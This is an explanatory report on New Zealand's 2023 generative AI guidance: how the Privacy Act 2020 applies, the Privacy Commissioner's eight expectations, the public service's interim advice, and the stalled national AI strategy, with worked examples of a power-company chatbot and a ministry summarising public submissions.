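# New Zealand's 2023 guidance on generative AI for organisations and the public service

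## The law, the offices and the unfinished AI strategy before 2023

Generative AI (GenAI) is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt. The best-known example in 2023 was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. By early 2023 it was widely used in New Zealand and elsewhere. New Zealand had no statute on AI, no rules on GenAI for the public service and no national AI strategy. It did have a general privacy law, a voluntary charter on government algorithms, and several officials who were each responsible for part of the government's digital work.

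On 25 May 2023, the Privacy Commissioner, who oversees the privacy law, set out expectations for every organisation on generative AI. In July, the officials who lead digital, data, privacy, procurement and cyber security work across government issued interim guidance for the public service. Neither document made new law, so both relied on existing statutes and offices for their force.

### The Privacy Act 2020

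The New Zealand Parliament's *Privacy Act 2020*, most of which took effect on 1 December 2020, was the statute with the most direct bearing on GenAI. It does not name particular technologies. It binds the Crown and covers ministers, government departments, local councils, businesses, non-profit bodies and individuals. The Act calls anyone it covers an "agency", which in plain terms means a public or private organisation. It does not cover members of Parliament acting in their official capacity, courts in their judicial work or news media in their news activities.

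The Act covers anything an overseas company does with personal information in the course of carrying on business in New Zealand. A company can be carrying on business there without having a local office, charging for its service or intending to make a profit. This matters for GenAI because foreign firms developed most of the tools the public uses, and some of those tools are free.

Under the Act, an organisation that gives information to another for storage or processing is also still responsible for it as the holder. If the second organisation uses the information for its own purposes, both count as holders. This rule is relevant to AI companies that train their models on what customers type.

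Under the Privacy Act, personal information is information about an identifiable individual, and it does not have to be true. The Privacy Commissioner's *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles*, published later in 2023, states that inaccurate or made-up information about a person is also personal information, including fake social media profiles and deepfake images. Its rough test is whether one can say who the information is about. A chatbot's invented claim about a named person therefore falls under the Act just as a true record would.

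The core of the Act is a list of information privacy principles (IPPs). There were 13 in 2023, and Parliament later added IPP 3A, on telling people when an organisation has collected their information from someone else. The principles govern why and how an organisation collects personal information, how it stores and checks it, how long it keeps it, and how it may use or disclose it. Most require only steps that are reasonable in the circumstances, and several have exceptions, for example for publicly available information or for research that does not identify anyone. The table lists the principles that matter most for GenAI.

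| Principle | What an organisation must do | Why it matters for GenAI |
|---|---|---|
| IPP 1 | Collect personal information only for a lawful purpose connected with its work, and only if that purpose requires it | Generating information about a person can count as collecting it |
| IPPs 2 and 3 | Collect it from the person concerned, and explain the collection to that person | Developers draw training data from many sources, often without the person's knowledge |
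| IPP 4 | Collect it by lawful and fair means, with particular care for children | People may not realise that a service gathers their words for training |
| IPP 5 | Protect it against loss, unauthorised access and misuse | Staff who use outside tools may pass information to the provider |
| IPPs 6 and 7 | Give people access to their information and respond to requests to correct it | A trained model may offer no practical way to find or change it |
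| IPP 8 | Take reasonable steps to check accuracy before using or disclosing it | GenAI tools produce confident errors |
| IPPs 10 and 11 | Use and disclose it only for the original purpose or a directly related one, unless an exception applies | Training an AI tool may be a new purpose |
| IPP 12 | Disclose it overseas only under certain conditions | Many providers are foreign, though storage or processing on a customer's behalf is not disclosure |

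### Who was responsible for what

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster since July 2022, must by law act independently. The Commissioner's functions include public education, public statements on privacy, advice to ministers and organisations, and inquiries into any practice or technical development that may infringe privacy. These functions cover statements on new technology. In carrying them out, the Commissioner must weigh the ability of government and business to work efficiently. The Commissioner must also take account of cultural perspectives on privacy, a duty the regulator cites as the basis for its advice on Māori views of AI.

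Parliament gave the Commissioner power to investigate complaints, demand documents, issue codes of practice and serve compliance notices, as well as to give advice. An organisation could ignore a statement about GenAI without breaking any rule, but it could still face an investigation if its use of the tool breached the Act.

Inside government the picture was more scattered. New Zealand gives certain officials, known as system leaders, the task of setting direction across the public service in one field:

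- The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) was the chief executive of the Department of Internal Affairs, whose task was to drive digital transformation across the public service.
- The Government Chief Privacy Officer (GCPO), an official in the same department, supported privacy practice in government agencies. The title is easy to confuse with the Privacy Commissioner's, but the GCPO is not a regulator.
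- The Government Chief Data Steward was the chief executive of Stats NZ, the national statistics office. This role covered the safe and ethical use of data that the government holds, including the direction for new uses of data.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised on information security. It is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), a signals intelligence agency.

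The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) was responsible for the digital economy, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advised on cyber security policy. Each of these agencies dealt with some part of AI, but none was responsible for all of it. In June 2022 David Clark, then Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications, told Cabinet that his portfolio had no formal mechanism for resolving digital issues that did not clearly belong to one agency. His paper, released as MBIE's *Approval of the Digital Strategy for Aotearoa and its first Action Plan* (2022), proposed a Digital Executive Board of four of the departments involved. The board would have no power to direct other agencies, and each member would remain solely accountable for its own services.

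The same was true of system leaders generally, who mostly advised while the chief executive of each government agency decided. In early 2023 a chief executive could block ChatGPT, permit it or leave the matter to staff, provided the agency complied with the Privacy Act and its other legal duties.

### The Algorithm Charter

In May 2018 two ministers, Clare Curran and James Shaw, announced a related commitment, a stocktake of how government agencies used algorithms to analyse people's data (Scoop, *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake*). The Government Chief Data Steward led the review with the GCDO, and Stats NZ and the Department of Internal Affairs published an assessment later that year.

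The *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* followed in 2020. MBIE's August 2020 progress update, *Digital Technologies Industry Transformation Plan*, describes it as a commitment by government agencies to manage how they use algorithms with regard to privacy, transparency and unintended bias. Agencies also agreed to reflect the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. The government planned to review the charter after twelve months.

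The charter was voluntary, bound only the agencies that signed it, and reflected the technology of its time. Stats NZ's *National Action Plan 2018-2021 End of Term Report* defines the algorithms under review as automatic decision-making processes that computer programs use to identify patterns in data. That definition fits software that scores a benefit claim or flags a traveller at the border, but it is a poor fit for a policy adviser asking a public chatbot to tidy up a briefing, which was the more pressing problem in early 2023. The charter's general commitments could still guide an agency, but they did not specify what its staff could type into ChatGPT.

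### Attempts at a strategy, 2018 to 2022

The government had first promised something broader five years earlier. On 2 May 2018 Curran, who held the digital services and communications portfolios, called for an AI action plan and an ethical framework. According to the New Zealand Government's *Government will move quickly on AI action plan* (2018), both were urgently needed and New Zealand was lagging behind comparable countries. She made the call at the launch of *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the AI Forum, an industry body that wanted a cohesive national strategy. As a first step, Curran promised to formalise the government's relationship with a University of Otago centre on law and emerging technologies.

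The algorithm stocktake, announced later that month, led to a report and then to the charter. The action plan is harder to trace. When MBIE listed the government's existing AI work in August 2020, it named the charter, the algorithm assessment, some research it had supported and the work of an advisory Digital Council. It did not mention an action plan or explain the omission.

By then the idea of a strategy had moved into industry policy. MBIE and the trade body NZTech were preparing an industry transformation plan for the long-term development of the digital technologies sector, and participants in their 2019 workshops had asked for a national AI strategy. MBIE agreed to begin scoping one with the AI Forum. It planned to consult key partners in August and September 2020 and to advise the incoming government in October on the strategy's scope, process and vision.

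This attempt got further. Before a summit in Auckland on 12 May 2021, MBIE supplied the text of the AI Forum's *Introducing Aotearoa's proposed AI cornerstones*, which set out a working vision of "people centred, inclusive and ethical AI" and asked industry to test six proposed areas of work. The AI Forum's *Building better AI in Aotearoa* lists them:

- a uniquely New Zealand approach
- human-centred and trusted AI
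- investment in the AI economy
- preparing the workforce
- the country's place in the world
- "enabling foundations" to support the rest

The strategy's cornerstone on trusted AI would have overlapped most with the 2023 guidance. The AI Forum said it covered the ethical and regulatory frameworks and standards needed to make AI safe to develop and adopt. But the cornerstones were only headings, and MBIE had yet to attach actions and timelines to them. Clark introduced the strategy at the summit, and a draft for further consultation was to follow.

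In January 2022 MBIE's *Digital Technologies Draft Industry Transformation Plan 2022-2032* (2022) said that New Zealand still lacked a national AI strategy. It repeated, almost word for word, a warning from the 2020 update that a country without a plan would follow international trends instead of setting its own course. AI had its own workstream, but the draft treated it as a longer-term source of growth, behind software exports and interactive media. MBIE said it would trim the proposed actions based on feedback, the 2022 Budget and the resources that industry and government could commit.

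The Department of Internal Affairs published *The Digital Strategy for Aotearoa* in September 2022, with trust, inclusion and growth as its themes. It was a national digital strategy, not an AI strategy. Tech New Zealand had argued in a submission that AI should be a foundation of the whole document instead of one item under growth. According to MBIE's Cabinet paper, the strategy did not focus on how government agencies used digital technologies in their own operations. Officials consulted the Privacy Commissioner on the Cabinet paper, and the Commissioner wanted more recognition of privacy's role in building trust.

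The clearest mention of AI was in the accompanying plan, the New Zealand Government's *2022–23 Action Plan for the Digital Strategy for Aotearoa* (2022). It named data ethics and AI as one of four issues the government knew it had to tackle, alongside cyber security, digital inclusion and digital twins (virtual models of real objects and systems), but devoted none of its 11 flagship initiatives to AI. The roadmap listed a Data, Ethics and Artificial Intelligence Centre for 2025, with the note "not yet funded or committed into work programme". Until then, the government would try to build data ethics skills in the public sector and keep exploring whether such a centre was worth having.

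The final industry transformation plan came out shortly before the Budget of 18 May 2023. The plan sorted its initiatives into immediate and future areas of focus, according to *Government releases the Digital Technologies Industry Transformation Plan*, a summary by the law firm Russell McVeagh. Exports, marketing, skills and Māori enterprise were immediate. The AI strategy was among the future areas, which needed more scoping and money before they could proceed.

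These papers suggest that the strategy stalled because it lacked priority and funding. Clark told Cabinet in 2022 that data ethics and AI had no dedicated resources, while that year's Budget provided money for rural connectivity and cyber security. But this is an inference from where AI stood in successive plans. The papers do not record a decision to drop the strategy or explain why the draft promised in 2021 never became one. MBIE also withheld several passages about future investment from the released Cabinet paper, which limits its use as evidence. There is even less evidence about Curran's 2018 action plan, so a shortage of money is only a guess in that case. New Zealand did not have a national strategy until July 2025, by which time it was "the only OECD country without an AI strategy", according to MBIE's *Going for Growth*.

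## The Privacy Commissioner's expectations, April to September 2023

In early April 2023, before issuing any guidance of his own, Webster called on privacy regulators to work out how best to protect people's rights as GenAI spread. According to IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, he asked how a tool built in the United States could comply with other countries' privacy laws. He also asked who would make sure that ChatGPT respected Māori culture and the sensitivities around Māori data. By then, Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Canada's privacy commissioner had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

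Webster also sent a letter to New Zealand's public sector bodies. In it he cautioned them not to rush into GenAI before they had properly assessed it, and said a whole-of-government response was needed, according to a 25 May media release (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2023). The release does not date the letter, which may have come before or after the April call. The expectations Webster published on 25 May dealt with proper assessment, while the whole-of-government response was a matter for the system leaders.

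### The seven points of 25 May

The office was worried about four risks: personal information in training data, prompts that a provider might keep or disclose, confident errors and bias in the output, and tools that cannot give people access to their information or correct it. Its release did not match the seven points to particular IPPs, so the links below come from the Act and the September 2023 guidance. Some of the points go beyond what any IPP requires.

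1. Senior leaders and the privacy officer should be involved in deciding whether and how to use GenAI. Otherwise staff may adopt public tools on their own and paste in customers' details. No IPP requires leadership approval, but the Act treats what employees do in their jobs as the organisation's own actions. It also requires organisations to have a privacy officer, as Webster (2023), in *Privacy Commissioner speech to EMA about AI*, reminded an employers' association that September.
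2. The organisation should ask whether a GenAI tool is necessary and proportionate, or whether another approach would do. The risk is that it exposes personal information for little benefit. The nearest principle is IPP 1, on the purpose of collection, but it contains no explicit test of proportionality, so the expectation is broader.
3. It should carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a written analysis of the risks to personal information, before it puts the system into use. This includes seeking feedback from affected communities, including Māori, and asking the provider how it designed privacy protections into the product. No IPP requires a PIA. Its value is that it tests a project against all of them while the organisation can still change course.
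4. It should tell customers in plain language that it uses GenAI and how it manages the risks. Webster's reason was that many people would be uncomfortable with the technology or would not understand what it meant for them. IPP 3 requires reasonable steps to tell people why an organisation is collecting their information and who will receive it, but not which software it uses.
5. It should have procedures for checking accuracy and for handling requests to see or correct personal information. These are duties under IPPs 6, 7 and 8. In September the office added that organisations should verify who is asking, because AI makes it easier to impersonate someone and request their file.
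6. A person should review the output before the organisation acts on it. This supports IPP 8, on accuracy, because GenAI tools can state false things about people with great confidence. The reviewer should also check whether the output could re-identify someone whose details the organisation had removed from the prompt.
7. Staff should not enter personal or confidential information unless the provider has explicitly confirmed that it does not retain or disclose it. The alternative is to strip out anything that identifies a person. IPPs 5, 10, 11 and 12 are all relevant here, although confidential business information that is not about a person falls outside the Privacy Act altogether.

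On 6 June Webster said it was up to individual government agencies and companies to decide whether and how to use AI, according to RNZ's *Government ministry blocks AI technology from staff use* (2023). If the risks were too high, he expected them not to go ahead.

### The June update and the September guidance

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner updated its expectations on 15 June in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The list grew to eight points because engagement with Māori, which in May had been only part of the privacy impact assessment, became a separate point. Under the updated text, organisations should engage with Māori about how a tool might affect their communities and their taonga (treasures), which include information, and best practice is to work with tangata whenua, the indigenous people of the land, on procedures to identify and reduce the risks.

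The office explained its concerns more fully in September. Māori had told the office about systems developed overseas that did not work accurately for them, about organisations that collected Māori information without first building trust, and about being excluded from decisions on AI tools, including the Crown's. Webster was still calling for Māori perspectives on data and AI in July 2026, according to Waatea News' *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (2026).

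It is harder to tell what else changed in June, because the media release of 25 May was shorter than the full text published that day. The June text calls for leaders' explicit approval and warns of biased as well as inaccurate output. Neither phrase is in the release, but neither point was new in June, because Blythe, Taylor and Singh (2023) reported both on 25 May in *Generative AI*, a summary for the law firm Russell McVeagh.

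The June text also mentions algorithmic impact assessments and particular care with children. Both appear in the law firm Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner guidance on use of AI*, which is undated and could describe either version. The separate point on Māori is the only change the summaries support, since MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy in the age of intelligent machines* (2023) still listed seven points on 6 June. Webster himself confused the sequence in September, when he described the expectations he had issued in May as an eight-point system.

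In the week before that speech, the Privacy Commissioner published more detailed guidance on AI and the IPPs. It covered machine learning in general, software that classifies information or interprets speech and images, and the automation of tasks that people had done until recently. The office restated the eight expectations, then went through the principles, with questions to ask before buying a tool.

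The September guidance also qualified some of the earlier advice. A human reviewer may not be enough, because people overseeing automated systems often miss mistakes. Organisations that screen job applications with AI need to be very confident that the system is accurate and fair, because such tools have a poor track record. The exception for publicly available information may not cover training data from social media profiles that require a login. Even when a source is public, IPP 10 allows an organisation to reuse the information only if doing so would not be unfair or unreasonable, as IAPP had pointed out in April.

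The advice for small organisations was simpler. A good first step might be to tell customers about their plan to use AI and see whether they were comfortable with it. If the organisation was in doubt, the safest course was to keep personal information out of AI tools.

The June expectations and the September guidance are still the office's main advice on the subject, and its AI page directs readers to both (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2023). *New guidance gives agencies’ confidence about how Privacy Act works* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2026) lists new guidance for 2025/26 on topics including biometrics and children's safety, but none specifically on AI.

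### What happens to personal information in a prompt

The last point on the list depends on what the provider does with a prompt. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint, including the customer's name and address, into a GenAI tool, the legal position under section 11 of the Privacy Act depends on whose purposes the provider is serving.

If the provider only processes the text for the organisation, the organisation alone remains the holder, even if the provider is overseas. Neither sending the complaint to the provider nor returning the answer to the organisation counts as a use or disclosure, so the limits on disclosure in IPPs 11 and 12 do not apply. Under IPP 5, the organisation must still do everything reasonably within its power to prevent unauthorised use or disclosure.

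If the provider also uses the complaint for its own purposes, such as training a future model, both it and the agency that sent the complaint hold the information, and the provider has its own duties under the Act. Section 11 does not expressly say that the original transfer then becomes a disclosure, but the Commissioner reads the Act that way for overseas providers. According to the September guidance, sending information to an overseas provider for storage or processing falls outside IPP 12 only if the provider does not use it for its own purposes.

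A disclosure needs a ground under IPP 11, such as the customer's authorisation or a purpose directly related to the one for which the organisation obtained the information. It would be hard to argue that improving a vendor's product is directly related to resolving a complaint. If the provider is overseas, the organisation must also satisfy IPP 12, for example by having reasonable grounds to believe that the provider does business in New Zealand and is subject to the Act, or by having a contract that requires comparable protection. For a large provider with many New Zealand customers, IPP 12 may be easier to satisfy than IPP 11.

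The terms of service therefore matter, because two versions of the same chatbot can have different legal consequences if only one trains on what customers type. The office suggested that organisations prefer tools they can run offline, or contracts that stop the provider from training on their input. Its expectation is stricter than section 11 in one respect. The Act allows a provider to store information on a customer's behalf, but the office expects the provider to confirm that it does not retain the information at all. The system leaders' interim guidance in July was stricter still for the public service.

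### A customer-service chatbot under the expectations

In his September speech, Webster gave the example of a business that wants a GenAI chatbot on its website to answer common questions and take details for follow-up. For a power company, the eight points might apply as follows.

The company's leaders and privacy officer would first compare the chatbot with simpler options, such as a better help page. A chatbot that only explains tariffs doesn't need a customer's name or account number, and IPP 1 prohibits the company from requiring identifying details that it does not need for its purpose. The PIA would cover the provider's terms and how the company will test the chatbot's answers before launch and over time. The company would also talk to Māori customers and communities, who might be concerned about a system trained mostly on overseas material.

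A notice would tell customers before a conversation starts that they are dealing with an AI tool and what happens to their messages. The company should keep a phone number and an online form for people who do not want to use the tool. Chat records that identify a customer are personal information, so staff need to be able to find them when that customer asks for a copy, and to correct any errors.

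Human review is hard to apply to a chatbot, which replies before anyone can check the answer. The guidance calls for review before the organisation acts on an output, so the company could let the chatbot answer general questions and have staff decide on refunds or disconnections. But a customer may act on a wrong answer long before anyone at the company sees it. This is probably why the office's own questions about chatbots concentrate on testing their reliability.

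The last point raises a different problem because customers type the prompts. The company can ask them to leave out sensitive details, but some will include them anyway. The company's main protection is a contract that bars the provider from keeping the conversations or training on them.

### What was binding

The expectations were not binding, but they may carry some weight in a dispute. An organisation that ignored the regulator's published advice could find it harder to show that it took the reasonable steps many of the IPPs require.

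The Act itself is enforceable. People who think an organisation has breached their privacy can complain to the Commissioner, and the case can go on to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The Tribunal can order an organisation to stop, make it put things right, and award damages for financial loss or for humiliation and injury to feelings. Lack of intent is no defence, so a company whose staff had been pasting client notes into a chatbot could not escape liability by showing that it had meant no harm.

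The Commissioner can also serve a compliance notice, which requires an organisation to remedy a breach, without first assessing whether anyone has suffered harm. The Commissioner must give the organisation a chance to comment beforehand, and the organisation has 15 working days to appeal. If it does not comply, the Commissioner can ask the Tribunal for an order. Disobeying that order without a reasonable excuse is an offence, with a maximum fine of NZ$10,000. Failing to report a serious privacy breach to the Commissioner carries the same maximum fine. The Act has no civil penalty for breaching an IPP. The Commissioner can audit an organisation's personal information only at that organisation's request.

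In May 2023 Webster said that his office would investigate GenAI use where appropriate. New Zealand appears to have had no completed investigation or ruling on the subject since then, and his two November 2026 statements on guidance and law reform do not mention one. Canada's privacy commissioner has gone further, finding a complaint about ChatGPT well founded and conditionally resolved (*Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*). OpenAI had agreed, among other measures, to significantly limit the personal information it uses to train new models.

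### The debate over penalties and reform

Critics questioned the strength of the Act as soon as the expectations came out. In *Amid generative AI frenzy, Privacy Commissioner sounds a warning*, Griffin called the seven points sensible but noted that the legislation behind them was widely considered weak. He cited University of Auckland academics who found that the Act lacked an adequate system of fines and a right to be forgotten, and did not specifically address algorithms, profiling or automated decisions. Nikki Chamberlain, a senior law lecturer at the university, told RNZ in June that New Zealand needed legislation covering AI.

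Webster thought at the time that existing law already covered GenAI and, according to Griffin, that he had enough powers to deal with its misuse. He told the employers' association that the Act, through its rules on personal information, was New Zealand's only legislation regulating AI. After a two-day forum of privacy regulators that year, he argued that cooperation between them would give policymakers more room to decide whether new rules were needed (the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy regulators seek to work together to address AI issues*).

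The two sides disagreed less than it seems. The Act can apply to every use of personal information in GenAI and still give organisations little financial reason to comply. Webster himself increasingly argued that this incentive was too weak. By April 2024 he wanted tougher fines and was considering new rules for AI and biometrics, according to RNZ's *A 'lack of consequences' for managing personal information poorly* (2024). In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Act 2020 turns 5* (2025), he called for significant fines, a right to have personal information erased and stronger protections against automated decisions. The Auckland academics had identified much the same gaps in 2023.

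Parliament has since added IPP 3A, which requires organisations to tell people when they collect information about them indirectly. It took effect on 1 May 2026. It does not apply to information collected before that date and has an exception for publicly available information, so it may have little effect on developers' use of web pages for training.

In 2026, a large health data breach showed the limits of the Commissioner's powers. Hackers stole patient information from Manage My Health, an online health service, in December 2025. Webster found that the company and the public health agency Health NZ had both failed to take reasonable security measures, according to Digital Watch's *New Zealand Privacy Commissioner finds Manage My Health and Health NZ breached*. The same enforcement system would apply to a GenAI breach, although this case did not involve GenAI. The office planned to issue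 compliance notices, which cannot lead to civil penalties under current law, according to Buddle Findlay's *The OPC's Phase 1 Inquiry*. In June the Green Party proposed court-ordered penalties of up to $10 million for companies, or more where the commercial gain or turnover was large enough (Green Party's *Bigger fines needed for companies that breach privacy* (2026)).

Webster renewed his call on 25 November 2026 in *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2026). He said that AI was increasing the risks to privacy, that compliance with the Act was still too low and that organisations often considered privacy only after they had bought the technology. In his office's 2026 survey, 73% of New Zealanders supported large court-ordered fines for serious breaches, 70% supported a power to audit organisations and 67% supported small fines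 for lesser breaches. Support has stayed high but has not grown since March 2025, when about three quarters supported each of these powers. The share worried about government agencies and businesses using AI to make decisions about people rose five points in a year, to 67% (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2026).

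## The interim guidance for the public service, March to September 2023

In March 2023 MBIE blocked its staff from using ChatGPT and several other AI tools. It worried that staff might enter sensitive information that could later resurface, and it wanted time to work out whether the tools were safe to use. According to its internal documents, which RNZ reported on 6 June, there were "no rules or guidelines for all government agencies" on the subject.

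The Department of Internal Affairs had not banned its own staff from using AI tools, so two of the departments most involved in digital policy had different positions on the same software. A spokesperson for the GCDO told RNZ that guidance for all government agencies would come soon. Frith Tweedie of the consultancy Simply Privacy thought it reasonable for an agency to pause while it decided what to allow, and said a full ban might suit agencies with particularly sensitive information.

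### The release on 26 July

The guidance came out on 26 July, according to Lane Neave's *DIA Guidance on using Generative AI in the Public Sector*, a law firm's summary. At 8 am that day Peter Hughes, the Public Service Commissioner and head of the public service, emailed the chief executives of government agencies. He told them that he was making Paul James, the GCDO, responsible for leading AI across the public service. Hughes (2023), in *System leadership of artificial intelligence*, expected the role to cover four things:

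- coordinating governance and standards with the other system leaders
- overseeing the uptake of AI, starting with an overall picture of how agencies were using it
- supporting agencies, including through a community of practice where staff could share experience
- working with providers on protections for the AI in the services they sold to government

Hughes said the finer details had not been settled. The work would come under the Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications, and James would develop it with the chief executives and other system leaders. Hughes did not mention new funding or any power to direct other agencies.

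The email may only have formalised an existing arrangement. Stats NZ's *Responsibilities for AI sit across different agencies* (2023), a chart dated 18 July, already listed the Department of Internal Affairs as the public service lead for AI. It also listed MBIE as responsible for using AI to grow the economy, and the Ministry of Justice for protecting privacy and human rights. James's new role covered the government's own use of AI, so it did not settle who would write a national strategy.

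New Zealand Government's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023) is a 13-page document with a separate one-page summary. It is joint advice from the system leaders for data, digital, procurement, privacy and cyber security, who are not individually named. Lane Neave says the Department of Internal Affairs released it in conjunction with Stats NZ and the NCSC. The contact list is consistent with this: the department takes questions on digital matters, procurement and public service privacy, Stats NZ on data, and the NCSC on information security.

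The head of the GCSB, not the NCSC, was the system leader for cyber security and also the Government Chief Information Security Officer, according to GCSB's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Bridget White was acting head at the time. The Chief Information Security Officer sets information security standards across government and draws on the NCSC's knowledge of current threats.

The Privacy Commissioner did not join in issuing the guidance, although it lists his expectations as further reading. The guidance was for the people in charge of procurement, data, digital, privacy and security in each government agency. The system leaders wanted them to work together on a policy for their agency, so most public servants would get their rules from their employer.

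### Information and uses to avoid

The system leaders "strongly recommended" that agencies follow the first two rules in the table and "recommended" that they follow the other four.

| Grade | Advice | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Don't use GenAI for data classified SENSITIVE or above | A leak could be catastrophic for society, the economy and public services |
| Strongly recommended | Don't enter personal information into tools outside the agency's environment | A leak could harm people and their trust in government |
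| Recommended | Avoid entering personal information into tools inside the agency's network | Acceptable only if non-personal or synthetic (artificial) data will not do and the agency has addressed all potential harms |
| Recommended | Avoid "shadow IT", meaning tools that staff use without the IT department's approval | It could weaken security, cause privacy breaches or disrupt services |
| Recommended | Avoid entering information that the agency would withhold under the Official Information Act (OIA) | Improper access or use could badly damage public trust |
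| Recommended | Avoid GenAI for business-critical information and systems, and for public-facing channels | Its output can be wrong, incomplete, biased or hard to explain |

SENSITIVE is a level in the government's security classification system, above IN-CONFIDENCE. The first rule therefore does not cover a great deal of ordinary government information, but the OIA rule covers much of it. The OIA lets the public request government information and lists grounds on which agencies can withhold it, such as personal privacy and commercial harm. Even a routine message can contain information that the rule covers. When officials released Hughes's email under the OIA, they removed his phone number and some recipients' addresses on privacy grounds.

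The OIA rule is also hard to apply. For many of the grounds, an agency must weigh its reason for withholding information against the public interest in release. An employee deciding whether to enter information into a chatbot would have to predict the answer to a request that nobody had made. The wording also leaves unclear how strict the rule is, because the heading says to avoid entering such information while the explanation says only to take care.

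ITP, a professional body for IT workers, objected early to the rule on business-critical and public-facing uses. Its *DIA issues its guidance on how to use generative AI in* (2023) called the advice fairly sensible overall but predicted that this rule "won't age well", citing Microsoft's Copilot, which would soon let public servants summarise policy documents and draft reports within software the government already used. This is a better argument for internal tools than for public ones, because staff can check a summary before they rely on it, while a public chatbot's mistakes go straight to the person who asked.

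### The ten "do's"

The rest of the advice consists of ten "do's". Agencies should get senior approval for decisions on GenAI and write a policy. They should check the output for errors and bias, and make sure people with the right authority and skills decide what to do with it. They should also tell the public what they use GenAI for, and be able to handle requests to see or correct personal information. They should be cautious with open-source AI, meaning software whose code others can inspect and reuse. The remaining five do's cover privacy, security, Te Tiriti o Waitangi (the Treaty of Waitangi), procurement and testing.

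On privacy, the system leaders asked for a PIA before any testing or use of GenAI, whereas the Privacy Commissioner expected one only before an organisation put a system into use. Under the interim guidance, senior leaders should approve the PIA and the agency should send a copy to the GCPO, who could then see where agencies needed more support. The system leaders also advised agencies to anonymise data and limit who could see the output.

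The system leaders' main security concern was that the provider of an outside tool could probably see every prompt, and the agency would have little way of knowing where the provider stored the text or what it did with it. Many cloud services carry a similar risk, but GenAI was so new that agencies had no well-understood audit reports to rely on. The leaders advised agencies to opt out of letting providers train on their data where possible. They also warned that attackers could use GenAI to deceive staff and that the code it produced was often insecure, so they advised agencies to review AI-written code thoroughly before putting it into a live system.

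The advice on Te Tiriti was that agencies should work with iwi (tribes) and other Māori partners wherever a tool might use Māori data or affect Māori, including through the services they receive. The system leaders used the words "strongly recommend" for this and for human oversight of GenAI output, as well as for the two headline rules. Agencies should be able to explain why they were considering GenAI and what Māori data it involved, and should know whether that data was tapu (which the later web version explains in terms of sensitivity and risk) or noa (free from the restrictions of tapu). The system leaders suggested using existing relationships and considering shared decisions or Māori-led approaches. They acknowledged that Māori representatives held varying and sometimes strong views on the government's use of GenAI.

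The procurement advice covered existing suppliers as well as new purchases. A supplier might add GenAI to a service it already provided, so an agency needed to know about the change and, ideally, control it. Contracts could protect against privacy, security and ethical risks. They could also address technology that quickly became obsolete and the difficulty of leaving a vendor whose product did not work with other systems.

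The system leaders recommended testing tools in sandboxes, which are controlled environments separate from the live system. They advised staff to start with lower-risk data and try the tool under different conditions. Staff should also check whether it worked accurately and fairly for New Zealanders, since a model's training data might not suit the country.

The guidance suggested modest uses for GenAI, including checking a job advertisement for bias or overly complex language, translating code between programming languages, explaining an error message and looking for vulnerabilities in code. Security analysts could also use it to help write searches during an incident. These examples are much narrower than the benefits listed earlier in the document, such as personalised public services. Personalisation would normally require personal information and a public-facing channel, and the guidance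 advised against both.

Another approved example was impact analysis during policy development. This is harder to reconcile with the OIA rule, because agencies can often withhold advice that ministers are still considering. An analyst could ask about a policy in general terms but would have to be careful about pasting in a draft. In its second commentary, *AI wrap Friday 28th July*, ITP had expected the government to go further and rule out GenAI for writing policy, regulation or legislation.

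Australia had issued its own interim guidance earlier in July. According to Information Age's *Government warns on generative AI use*, it described using GenAI to make decisions or write application code as an "unacceptable risk". New Zealand allowed AI-written code after a thorough review. The Australian guidance was not binding either, and the Department of Home Affairs blocked ChatGPT except for experiments it approved case by case, as iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases* reported.

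### Summarising public submissions

Suppose a ministry has received 200 public submissions on support for people who care for sick relatives. Each gives a name and a town, and many describe an illness in the family. A policy adviser wants a two-page summary of the main arguments and considers pasting the submissions into the free version of ChatGPT.

Under the system leaders' guidance, the adviser should not do this, because the submissions contain personal information and the tool is outside the ministry's environment. Under the last of the Privacy Commissioner's expectations, which Scoop published in May, the adviser also should not do it unless the provider has confirmed that it neither retains nor discloses what users enter.

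If the ministry found an outside provider that confirmed it would not keep or disclose anything, the adviser could meet the Commissioner's condition and move on to his other expectations, such as the PIA and human review. But the system leaders' advice would still be no, because they made no exception for a provider's assurances or for submissions that the ministry had already published with the authors' names.

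Removing the identifying details would help under both documents, but deleting names may not be enough. In a small town, a rare illness and a family's circumstances could together identify a carer. The adviser would also have to remove anything the ministry would withhold under the OIA, such as a care company's confidential costs, and all this editing might take longer than reading the submissions.

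If the ministry has a GenAI tool inside its own network, the strong rule on outside tools no longer applies, but the adviser should still avoid entering personal information unless both conditions in the table are met. Synthetic data is useful for testing the tool, but the ministry cannot learn from it what real people said. For most submissions, the adviser could remove names and other identifying details without changing the argument, so the first condition would not be met and the adviser should remove them. That condition might be met for a submission that makes no sense without the carer's personal story.

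The second condition is that the ministry has addressed "all potential harms", which no organisation could prove. The one-page summary leaves out the word "all", and a reasonable reading is that the ministry must deal with the risks its PIA identifies. The ministry would also need senior approval for the PIA, and a person would have to check the summary of submissions against the originals. The Commissioner would also expect a PIA and human review, but he did not tell organisations to avoid putting personal information into a tool that neither retains nor discloses it.

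This comparison depends on what counts as the agency's environment, which the system leaders did not define. They used "environment" and "network" interchangeably. A contracted cloud tool can run under the agency's account while the text is processed on the provider's servers, so it is unclear which rule applies. Under the stricter reading, agencies could not use personal information in many commercial tools, while under the looser one they could if they met the two conditions.

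The public service also faced tighter limits on customer-service chatbots. Webster gave one as an example of how a business could apply his expectations, but the system leaders advised government agencies to avoid all public-facing uses.

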